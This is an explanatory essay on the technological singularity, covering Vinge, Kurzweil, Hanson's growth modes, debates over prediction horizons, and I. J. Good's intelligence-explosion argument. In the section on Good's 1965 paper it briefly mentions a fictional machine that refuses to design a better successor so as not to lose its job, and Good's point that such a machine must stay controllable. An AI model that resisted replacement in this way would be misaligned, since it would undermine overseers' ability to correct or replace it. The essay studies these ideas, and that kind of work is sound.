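# The technological singularity as a break in human history: intelligence explosion, indefinite life extension and other routes

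## What "technological singularity" means

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which technology changes human affairs so deeply that earlier history is no longer a guide. Writers who use the term disagree about what would cause the change, whether it would take hours or decades, and how much anyone can know beforehand about life afterward. Some of this disagreement is about what would happen, but much of it comes from people using the same term for several ideas.

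### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of a friend and fellow mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how accelerating technology and changes in "the mode of human life" seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Ulam gives no date for the conversation and uses no quotation marks, so the phrase may be Ulam's own. The conversation was about technology in general, not machine minds, although von Neumann worked on a theory of automata late in life and Ulam mentions this elsewhere in the obituary. Ulam reports the conversation just after describing von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science.

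The term "essential singularity" comes from mathematics. A singularity of a function is a point where the function stops being well behaved, as 1/x does at zero. If the singularity is essential, the function swings between wildly different values however close one gets to the point, so nothing nearby suggests a value that would fit there. On the next page, Ulam describes von Neumann's forecasts of political events, which drew on an enormous knowledge of history, as "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function from the region where it is known into regions where it is not, but it cannot extend the function to an essential singularity. Read together, the two phrases imply that this kind of forecasting would fail at a singularity in history, though Ulam may not have intended the connection.

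Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, turned the phrase into a thesis about intelligence. Vinge first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to an interview quoted in the SF Dictionary's entry *Singularity*. A short piece followed in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which Vinge calls "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Borrowing a comparison from physics, Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will pass through a change that nobody today can see into, just as astronomers can't see into the middle of a black hole. Vinge also complained that a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in the intervening years, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

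A decade later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) argued in full that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. It could happen through superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, or biological improvement of the human intellect. Progress would then be much faster and would probably include creating still better minds, which is the core of the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion.

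Vinge knew Ulam's remark, but thought von Neumann seemed to have "normal progress" in mind. For Vinge, superhumanity is the essence of the event, and without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Since then the word has had a broad sense, which covers any technology that changes human life deeply enough, and a narrow sense, which requires minds greater than ours. A cure for ageing or a tenfold richer economy would count in the narrow sense only if such minds had brought it about.

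The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a mass readership and loosened its meaning again. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) defined the Singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and far-reaching that it irreversibly alters human existence. This definition is based on the pace of change, although Kurzweil also expects people to merge with machine intelligence along the way, and it describes a period where Vinge described a point in time. In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil grants that growth rates will stay mathematically finite, but expects changes so extreme that they will "appear to rupture the fabric of human history". The word "appear" is important because a smooth curve can look like a break to the people living on it. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) broadened the term further in *Singularity Hypotheses*, an overview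 that opens an academic collection, by listing robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology beside AI as possible causes.

### Nine meanings

By 2010 the senses had multiplied so far that Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine in the literature.

| Meaning | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
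| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent systems build still more intelligent ones in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | A mind appears that far exceeds the best humans in practically all intellectual work |
| Prediction horizon | Beyond some point, present knowledge no longer supports forecasts |
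| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for example when posthumans or machines succeed humanity |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis forces different dynamics |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the midpoint, where acceleration turns into slowing |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date |

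Some of these meanings are similar and others are nearly opposite. People who hold the inflexion-point view expect progress to slow down after the singularity, which is the reverse of what Kurzweil's readers expect. The inflexion point can even lie in the past. Sandberg cites a fit by D. J. LePoire to the history of physics that puts the midpoint in 1925, so in this sense the singularity in physics has already happened. Sandberg found few people, if any, who think infinite progress is plausible.

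None of the nine definitions mentions ageing or death. The phase transition comes closest, but only if people who live indefinitely count as a new form of human organisation. Vinge mentioned immortality in 1993, but as something that might become achievable after a singularity, not as a cause of one.

People who agree on what "technological singularity" means may still picture different events. The change might start with one system or small group pulling ahead, or it might spread through the whole economy. It might also be quick or slow. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) distinguished a "soft takeoff", which takes years and may have no clear beginning or end, from a "hard takeoff", which is over in perhaps less than 100 hours.

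### Three schools and their quarrels

Sandberg sorts most of this usage into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already made the same division and, within each school, distinguished a modest "core" claim from an ambitious "strong" claim.

The core claim of the accelerating-change school is that technological change speeds up further change, so anyone who extrapolates from the recent past will underestimate how much is coming. The strong form of the claim adds that this change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict roughly when a given technology will arrive.

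Yudkowsky calls the prediction-horizon school "Event Horizon", after the boundary of a black hole, which no signal from inside can cross. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind, not just in having more advanced devices. The strong claim adds that predicting a mind's actions requires at least equal intelligence, just as predicting the next move of the chess computer Deep Blue requires playing at its level. On this view, the future is wholly unpredictable once technology has improved on human brains.

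The intelligence-explosion school starts from the observation that intelligence is the source of technology. If technology can also raise intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. In the strong version of the claim, this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and minds advance far beyond the human level before physical limits stop them.

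The three core claims support one another, but the strong versions contradict one another. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast for 2099 based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If machines pass human intelligence well before 2099, the forecaster is predicting what superhuman minds will do, which is impossible under the strong event-horizon claim. The forecaster is also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after much faster thinkers take over the research, which contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim. Those two strong claims are also hard to reconcile, because "minds will improve rapidly until they hit physical limits" is itself a prediction about what happens beyond the horizon. Yudkowsky calls the result of mixing the schools "Singularity paste".

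The claim that a singularity would be totally unpredictable has held up worst of the strong claims. In a 1998 symposium, *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether an event that brought very steep progress and superintelligence, but turned out to be partly predictable, would count as a singularity. He thought the question was purely verbal but worth settling, and regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. If nothing could be known about the world afterwards, nobody could choose actions now for their effects on it, and trying to make the transition go well would be pointless. In the same symposium, the economist Robin Hanson objected to Vinge's picture of an "opaque wall across the future" and saw only the usual fog, perhaps somewhat thicker. Deep Blue supports Bostrom and Hanson better than it supports the strong claim,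 because a spectator who cannot guess one of its moves can still guess that it will beat most opponents. A prediction horizon is therefore best understood as a matter of degree, and it depends on which questions one is asking.

The same distinctions help in interpreting announcements from the past two years. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman (2025) declared that "we are past the event horizon", then forecast what 2026, 2027 and the 2030s would bring, although a horizon in Vinge's sense would make such forecasts impossible. In July 2026 Altman, who heads OpenAI, said on a podcast that "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), explained the word as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. In *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) used it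 to mean AI that drastically speeds up science and technology as a whole, until humans find it hard to keep up. Both men have a stake in companies that sell these systems. Either claim could be true while the other is false, and they need different evidence. Testing Altman's claim, as ABC News explained it, requires a measure of how much AI contributes to making better AI, while testing Clark's requires a measure of how fast the rest of science is moving.

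### The growth equation

Much of the quarrel over acceleration comes down to a single exponent. Let X be the stock of knowledge or technology and X′ the amount added each year. A simple model, which Sandberg takes from work by the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, is

X′ = gX^φ

Here g is a positive constant that sets the pace, and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Dividing both sides by X gives the percentage growth rate, gX^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as X grows. If φ equals 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, the rate rises as X grows. Growth is then hyperbolic, and its curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called the finite-time singularity.

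If X = 1 at the start and g = 0.01 a year, every version begins by growing at 1% a year. The solution is e^(0.01t) for φ = 1, 1/(1 − 0.01t) for φ = 2, and (1 + 0.005t)² for φ = 0.5.

| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |

Halfway to the critical date, the hyperbolic curve is only about a fifth higher than the exponential one, so the two are easy to confuse in noisy data. Nearly all the hyperbolic growth comes in the last decade. The φ = 2 curve is growing at 10% a year in year 90 and 100% a year in year 99, and in year 100 its formula requires division by zero.

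Any φ above 1 eventually produces an infinity, but the date depends heavily on how far above 1 it is. With these starting values, the infinity comes after 1/(0.01(φ − 1)) years, which is 100 years for φ = 2, 1,000 for φ = 1.1 and 10,000 for φ = 1.01. Sandberg's most confident conclusion is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. This is true of the curve's eventual shape, but it doesn't imply that the steep part will come within anyone's lifetime.

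A small change in the equation can also determine whether growth stays finite. Sandberg reports an exchange in which Kurzweil found exponents above 1 hard to justify and preferred to multiply X by its own logarithm. The equation X′ = (1 + log X)X then gives a double exponential, which grows extremely fast but is finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm makes the solution reach infinity at about t = 1.57. No historical record is likely to be good enough to tell the two equations apart.

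### What the infinity means

Hakenes and Irmen rejected the model because of the infinity. They argued that in a plausible account, knowledge must never become infinite at a finite date, and must not start from zero at a finite date in the past. The first condition rules out φ above 1. The second rules out φ below 1 (the φ = 0.5 curve above is at zero 200 years before the start), so only exponential growth meets both conditions.

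Sandberg answers that a simple model shouldn't be expected to hold for all time. Newton's law of gravity gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance. Physicists conclude that the law stops applying at very short distances, not that infinite forces exist or that the law is useless for planets. Similarly, long before the date when a growth model reaches infinity, something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of energy, materials or people, changes the pattern of growth. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, call such singularities "mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena" that foreshadow a change of regime.

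World population has already provided a test of this. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to a hyperbola, the φ = 2 curve, and titled their paper with the date when the curve reaches infinity, Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, and the population is still finite. Growth had begun to fall below the curve around 1970. The hyperbola described past growth fairly well but predicted later numbers poorly, though it did correctly indicate that the old pattern could not last.

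Hardly anyone claims that a technological singularity makes anything physical infinite, so the common objection that nothing physical becomes infinite does not refute the idea. Vinge wrote in his 2005 notes that a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". The date that enthusiasts often read off a hyperbola is at most the point when the model must fail. The equation does not show whether a slowdown, a collapse or a new and faster kind of growth comes next. It also has no term for intelligence, so it cannot distinguish Vinge's singularity from von Neumann's.

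### The proposed routes

Something other than the curve has to be the cause, and writers have proposed several candidates. Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that surpasses humans at every intellectual task, including designing machines. Other routes to greater-than-human intelligence start from people. Intelligence amplification raises human ability with interfaces, networks or biology, while brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. In accelerating growth, technology and wealth keep speeding up their own increase, without the need for any single invention. Self-reproducing industry would consist of machines and factories that build more of themselves, so output would no longer be limited by the supply of human workers. Indefinite life extension would remove ageing as a cause of death, and the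 gerontologist Aubrey de Grey calls the moment when medicine starts to outpace ageing the Methuselarity.

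## Three tests for a break in history

Comparing these routes requires a test for what counts as a break, and the literature contains at least three. The first is a jump in the growth rate, when the economy or the population starts doubling much faster than before. The second is a loss of predictability, when people can no longer forecast the future tolerably well. The third is a change in who acts, or in the basic conditions of human life. Only the third directly tests for a change in the kind of history being made, and not only in its speed or amount.

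Writers often switch between standards. Sandberg found several meanings mixed together even in Vinge's 1993 paper, and also noticed confusion over whether a singularity matters for its suddenness, its uniqueness or the long trend behind it. One way to distinguish the standards is to apply them to the past, since hardly anyone doubts that the origin of humans, farming and the Industrial Revolution were great changes.

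### A jump in the growth rate

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) is the most detailed attempt to find past jumps in growth. Hanson tried to reproduce estimates of total world output over two million years with a small number of exponential "modes", each with its own constant doubling time. Three were enough, and he named them hunting, farming and industry. He added an earlier trend, the growth in the size of the largest animal brains, as a reference point.

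| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 doublings of brain size |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 doublings of output |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 doublings of output |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times | more than 9.2 doublings of output |

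If a jump in the growth rate counts as a singularity, history already contains several. A forager who extrapolated the old growth rate would have been wrong about the farming era by a factor of about 250, and a farmer would have been wrong about the industrial era by a factor of about 140. Hanson adds that anyone who had predicted those jumps would have sounded as fantastic as someone who predicts another one now.

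Hanson does predict another, if a faster mode is possible. If the next speed-up matches one of the three in the table, the world economy would eventually double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The method's estimates of when this would start vary much more. If the industrial mode lasts for as much growth as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting the growth gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Three ratios are weak evidence for these predictions, especially since one compares brain size with economic output. In another version of the abstract, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

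The fit also yields an estimate of how abrupt each transition was. Hanson combines the old mode x and the new mode y in the formula

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, total output is the sum of the two modes' outputs. When a is large, total output follows the larger mode, so the economy switches quickly from one to the other. When a is close to zero, the change is slow. The best value for farming is 2.4, which Hanson explains by competition, since hunters and farmers needed the same land and labour and one way of life displaced the other. For industry it is 0.094. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming, so the two grew together for a long time.

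Hanson therefore calls the farming transition sharp and the industrial one gradual, but these labels are relative to each mode's own pace. In calendar time, the farming transition takes more than five times as long. Under the formula, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates. Hanson's parameters imply that the weight of farming rises from a tenth to nine tenths over about 2,400 years, while the weight of industry makes the same climb in about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234.

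All these numbers rest on poor data. Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so the economic historian Brad De Long inferred it from population, assuming that most people lived close to subsistence. Hanson's series has 54 points, but only two of them are earlier than 10,000 BC. One is about 10,000 people at 2 million BC, which genetic evidence suggests. The other is half a million people at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BC, which Hanson enters at 750,000 BC. An exponential curve through these two points doubles every 221,000 years, almost exactly the doubling time of the hunting mode, so the mode is little more than a line between two rough guesses. Hanson cites geneticists who "cannot reject exponential growth" over this period, but failing to reject it does not show that growth was exponential. He concedes in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias,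 that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

Later figures are uncertain too. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* uses De Long's series to estimate doubling times for world output, and finds that the first doubling after AD 1 took about 1,000 years. But it is quite possible that the estimate for AD 1 is wrong by a factor of two. If it is too low by that much, output did not grow at all in that millennium, and if it is too high, output quadrupled.

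Even the number of past jumps depends on the formula. Hanson also tried a sum of four exponentials, which has as many adjustable parameters as the three-mode model and fits nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. The sum splits the industrial era into two modes, one doubling every 58 years from about 1730 and the other every 15 years from 1903. A hyperbola fits much worse, with an average error of 10%, and reaches infinity in 2004. In an online discussion, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one participant who had built a statistical model of the same record pointed out that almost any curve will "fit" if the modeller doesn't specify how the errors behave. The participant also thought the data so bad that we might learn no more from elaborate mathematics than from verbal argument.

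The world economy has never grown fast enough to match the 6.3-year doubling time given for industry. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (Hanson 2004) puts the actual doubling time over the previous century at about fifteen years and describes the economy as slowly approaching the faster rate. On the fitted curve, the doubling time should have fallen to about twelve and a half years by 2020, but it has lengthened. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, the doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, the next took 20, and the one after that had already lasted more than 20 when the post appeared.

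Growth was far slower before farming than after it, and far slower before industry than after it. No plausible correction to the population figures would reverse this pattern, but the exact ratios between the growth modes, and any forecast based on them, are much less certain.

### A loss of predictability

The "opaque wall" that underlies Vinge's prediction horizon began as a problem for science-fiction writers. Vinge reported in 1993 that they had once been able to set unknowable civilisations millions of years in the future, but that honest extrapolation now led to the unknowable within decades. Even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to lie beyond the wall.

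Vinge explained the break by how fast different creatures can test solutions to problems. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each solution in the real world over many generations, with many animals dying in the process. Humans can ask "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that if people create minds that run such simulations much faster still, the new era will differ from the human past as much as humans differ from "the lower animals", and people will have to discard their existing models of the world. On this view, a person can no more foresee the world after a singularity than a goldfish can foresee human society.

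Hanson organised the 1998 symposium on Vinge's idea. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied, and an open debate followed for two weeks on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change.

The programmer Hal Finney challenged the animal comparison, using insects as his example. Insects probably don't understand anything in the human sense, so their failure to understand people proves little. A fairer test is whether the picture of the world that evolution has built into them still works around humans, and often it does. Butterflies avoid large animals, which also protects them from people who try to catch them. Fleas and cockroaches thrive around humans. Finney thought that humans could likewise reach some simple, correct conclusions about minds far beyond their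 own. He suggested that these might include Hanson's arguments from selection and evolution, which would apply to any competing creatures.

Finney's reply shows that some prediction is possible, but the example also shows that it might be of little use. A butterfly that flees from a net cannot anticipate a plough or an insecticide, so its predictions about humans can all be correct and still leave out whatever destroys the meadow.

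Hanson himself rejected the comparison, arguing that goldfish can't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, not because they are some number of steps lower on a ladder of intelligence. Humans can think abstractly, and they have language in which to state and follow almost any claim, so somebody could explain a strange new kind of mind to them even if they couldn't have invented it. Groups also manage things that no member understands alone. This is a good reason to doubt that the barrier to understanding would be total, although an explanation that takes a human team a century to follow would be little help in forecasting.

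The physicist Michael Nielsen looked for limits that bind every mind, however intelligent. Relativity almost certainly rules out sending signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover what future technology will be unable to do long before they know what that technology is. Bostrom drew his examples from economics and from the builders' motives. If many independent agents compete, economic rationality should explain some of their behaviour, and if the first superintelligence keeps the values its makers gave it, those values are a guide to what it will do. Bostrom accepted that such knowledge could be very abstract. Someone might correctly predict a civilisation devoted to pleasure without knowing what its pleasures feel like.

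These arguments put outer limits on the future but give little indication of its course. Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could predict how social, political and economic institutions would develop after machines became dominant, which is what most people would want to know. The dispute did narrow, however. Early in the open debate, Hanson was already mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and he had little objection to Vinge's milder phrase, "qualitatively less understandable".

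Another participant, Mike Lorrey, objected that the horizon moves away as people approach it, so nobody ever reaches the singularity. People at the front of technological change can see further ahead than their ancestors could, and they will see further still if technology also improves their minds. A sailor also sees further from higher up, and nothing happens to a ship when it reaches the place where the horizon used to be. If the prediction horizon is like this, it doesn't mark an event.

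A prediction horizon could mark a break in history if its distance from the present changed. Suppose well-informed people could once forecast everyday life thirty years ahead, and later the best of them could manage only three. That contraction would be an event with a rough date, even if the horizon kept moving. Vinge made a claim of this kind when he observed that science fiction writers had once seen the unknowable as millions of years away and now saw it as a few decades away, but his evidence is the impression of a small group of writers. A proper test would need forecasts on fixed questions, made by comparable people over a long period.

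The horizon also recedes only for people who keep up with the change. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would regard the singularity as a horizon, but he doubted that "the same person" would be the right description. A child includes everything that a four-cell embryo was, but calling the child an enhanced embryo seems to understate the change. Whether anyone crosses the horizon therefore depends on whether they are still the same person afterward.

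### A change of subject

In the philosophy of history, the subject of a history is whatever the history is about, such as a person, a nation or humanity as a whole. In ordinary historical development, the subject's condition changes but it remains the same subject, as when a colony becomes a republic and then a great power. Zoltán Boldizsár Simon (2019), in *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*, contrasts this with what he calls unprecedented change, which is "a change of the subject". Something new replaces the old subject and does not grow out of it.

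Simon argues that historians are badly equipped to recognise such a change, because modern historical writing developed as a way of making new things familiar. Historians look for the origins of a new thing in the past and tell a story of how it emerged from them. Max Weber did this when he traced capitalism to a Protestant work ethic. Bostrom does the same at the start of a history of transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology, when he says the desire for new capacities is as old as the species. Simon objects that this method produces a continuous story whether or not the continuity is the important part, without claiming that such stories are false.

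The longest of these stories has humanity as its subject. In *The story of humanity and the challenge of posthumanity*, Simon (2018) traces it to European thinkers of about 1750 to 1850. Immanuel Kant, for example, held that human reason could develop fully only in the species, never in an individual, which required a single humanity that persisted and improved across generations. Transhumanists often present themselves as heirs to this Enlightenment project. Simon points to a tension in their *Transhumanist FAQ*, which first defines the movement by its wish to improve the human condition and then refers to overcoming "fundamental human limitations". Improving the human condition continues the old story, but overcoming the limits that make people human might replace humanity with a new subject, and Simon finds "only change without continuity" between the two.

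Simon counts a technological singularity, along with nuclear war and climate catastrophe, as a leading example of unprecedented change. However, he is studying what Western societies expect, and he says his argument doesn't depend on whether any of these things will happen. He offers a distinction and evidence that it matters to how people now imagine the future, but no evidence that a new subject is coming.

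The distinction also needs to be more precise before it can serve as a test. Simon finds unprecedented change in the recent past too, for instance in the campaigns to remove statues of the colonial politician Cecil Rhodes. He interprets the protesters as denying that they belong to the same "we" as the people who put the statues up. If a change of moral identity is enough to create a new subject, nearly every generation could claim to be one. Simon also counts "complete alterations of the human condition" as unprecedented, although the subject whose condition has changed might still be human.

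This test has a strict version and a loose one. The strict version, which is closer to Simon's definition, requires a new kind of actor whose decisions shape events. The loose version allows the actors to stay the same, as long as some basic condition of all earlier human lives no longer holds. It is closer to what many people mean when they say that an invention changed everything, and it leaves more room for argument about which conditions are basic.

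Some cases fall between the two. Sandberg describes "metasystem transitions", in which separate units come together under a higher level of control. Single cells became multicellular organisms in this way, and individual animals became societies. The units survive and keep specialising, but they often come to depend on the whole, which can do things none of them could do alone. In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan argued that companies already fit this description. No single person can fully understand a Boeing 747, yet firms design and build them. If that makes a firm a superhuman actor, Sullivan wrote, then the singularity has already happened or is under way. But people still make a firm's decisions, which is a good reason to hesitate before calling it a new subject in the strict sense.

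### Humans, farming and industry

Applied to the three great changes of the past, the tests give different answers.

| Change | Growth rate | Predictability | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of humans | Possible jump, on very weak data | Nobody existed to make forecasts | New kind of actor |
| Farming | Large jump, spread over millennia | Long-range forecasts would have failed | Same actor, new conditions |
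| Industrial Revolution | Large jump, spread over centuries | Depends on the question | Same actor, new conditions |

The origin of humans passes the strict subject test more clearly than anything since, and Vinge chose it as his main analogy for what is coming. It brought almost no growth at the time, since a population of 10,000 that doubles every 224,000 years gains about one person in a thirty-year generation. The change also had no clear starting date, so a new subject can appear without any moment that a witness would recognise as a break. The predictability test barely applies, unless we imagine an outside observer watching the apes of two million years ago and trying to guess what would follow.

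Farming produced the largest speed-up in Hanson's table, but it too would have been hard to notice from within, because growth at the farming rate adds about 2.3% per generation. Farming populations had been expanding for several millennia before they came to dominate the total. A farmer in 5000 BC could probably have forecast a grandchild's life quite well, because it would be much like the farmer's own, but a forecast for several thousand years later would have missed cities, writing and states. People were still the same species, but they got their food differently and, in time, lived together differently. That is enough to pass the loose version of the subject test but not the strict one.

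The Industrial Revolution gives a mixed result on the predictability test. Hanson refitted his models using only data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts with the century that followed. The sum of four exponentials forecast a 35-fold rise in world output, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The three-mode model, which Hanson prefers, forecast only a 22-fold rise, largely because it placed the industrial transition around 2060. Hanson chose both formulas with the whole record in view, so the better result is less impressive than it looks. Even a perfect forecast of total output would not have predicted antibiotics, aeroplanes or nuclear weapons.

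The Industrial Revolution fails the strict subject test, and its contemporaries would have agreed. Simon dates the invention of humanity as the continuous subject of history to between about 1750 and 1850, which overlaps with the first century of industrialisation. While growth was accelerating as never before, European thinkers were becoming more confident that all of history was the development of a single subject.

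A new subject could also arrive without any acceleration. In Sandberg's simple model, human intelligence stays level while machine intelligence rises linearly. When the lines cross, the most capable actor is no longer human, even though progress is no faster that year than in any other. Sullivan imagined a more extreme case, in which humans dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist records "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP".

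## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good expected a new kind of actor and a sudden acceleration to arrive together, because the actor would cause the acceleration. Good worked on German ciphers with Alan Turing during the Second World War, and between 1951 and 1965 he wrote at least four times about machines that might outdo people. Most writers quote only the last and tidiest version, which leaves out some of the reasons and doubts he gave in the earlier ones.

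### The 1959 report on perceptrons

The explosion already appears in Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), an IBM research report based on a lecture from the previous December. Most of the report concerns the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a machine that would learn to tell shapes apart by strengthening connections between artificial neurons. Good had reservations about Rosenblatt's work. He listed the choice of "a good name" first among Rosenblatt's main contributions, and noted that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems.

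Near the end, Good considered what would happen if somebody built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. People could then use it to design an even better one, and an "explosion" would "clearly" follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Good thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

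Good also expected the change to be abrupt because he thought that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". There would then be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Chess programs, machine translation and speech recognition have since become useful while machines were still far from designing their successors. That counts against his argument for a short transition, though Good might not have called any of them a mechanical brain.

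Other people were also looking for thresholds. John von Neumann's theory of automata, published posthumously in 1966, included a critical size above which an automaton could produce others more complex than itself. In 1952 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch imagined a machine that collects parts, assembles a copy of itself and, because it can learn, "could make other machines better adapted to its environment". The post *A passage from McCulloch (1952) that nearly suggests Good's intelligence explosion* reprints these words. The word "nearly" is accurate because McCulloch does not add that better machines would also be better at making machines.

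Good had not taken that step in 1951 either. In a signed notice of a book on computers by Douglas Hartree, published in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, he guessed that machines would probably overtake humans intellectually once they could do their own programming. He thought such a machine might become "a modern oracle", but he did not discuss what it would build.

### From a lizard to Newton

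Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how engineers might reach the starting point. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms, so most of the difficulty should lie in the early stages. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and reach "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

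Explosive progress in science would follow, and Good explained in a note that "explosive" meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This is a modest standard, since progress that was ten times faster than in the past for twenty years and then stalled would meet it.

Good also considered how the idea might fail. Machines might turn out to be "merely fantastically useful", with immense memories and little inspiration. If machine intelligence had a ceiling of this kind, the main hope of explosive progress would be specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, but suggested that one could exist if brains above a certain size ran into "insuperable problems of organisation", as firms and countries do when they grow too large. He preferred other explanations for why people are not cleverer, such as the risk of becoming top-heavy.

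An editor of the volume also objected that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, but the objection also applies to more credible subjects, because a lack of necessary evidence can delay even a fast thinker.

### The paragraph of 1965

The version that became famous is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long paper that he developed from talks in 1962 and 1963. The argument takes up one short paragraph and has five steps:

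1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

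Steps 1 and 2 establish that the machine would be a better designer than any person. The definition covers every intellectual activity, so a machine that excelled at chess but was poor at engineering would not meet it. However, a definition cannot show that such a machine is possible or that anyone will build one.

Step 3 is less secure, because "better" could mean two things. The machine could certainly design better machines than a person could, but the explosion requires it to design machines better than itself. People designed the first machine, so a superior designer should be able to improve on it if their design left room for improvement. But the definition compares the machine with "any man", whereas a large group would have built it over many years, using the work of many others. A machine that outthinks every individual in the group might still be a worse designer than the group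 as a whole. The word "far" in the definition makes this less likely, but Good does not specify how large the machine's advantage must be.

Good addressed two objections. The first came from a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good answered that even a selfish machine could acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself "out of all recognition". B. V. Bowden raised the second on British television in 1962, saying that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence because making human brains by the usual method is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that one costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent.

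The paper relies on that estimate alone to get from human-level intelligence to ultraintelligence. Good gives no calculation for it. Three years earlier, he had expected that going from a baby to something better than Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost.

### The rest of the paper

Most of the paper, which is more than fifty pages long, is about the brain. Good thought that designers would need to understand the brain or human thought better, and he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies. A cell assembly is a large group of neurons that are active together for up to about half a second and meanwhile tend to suppress activity in the rest of the cortex. Each corresponds roughly to a single element of conscious thought, such as a familiar word.

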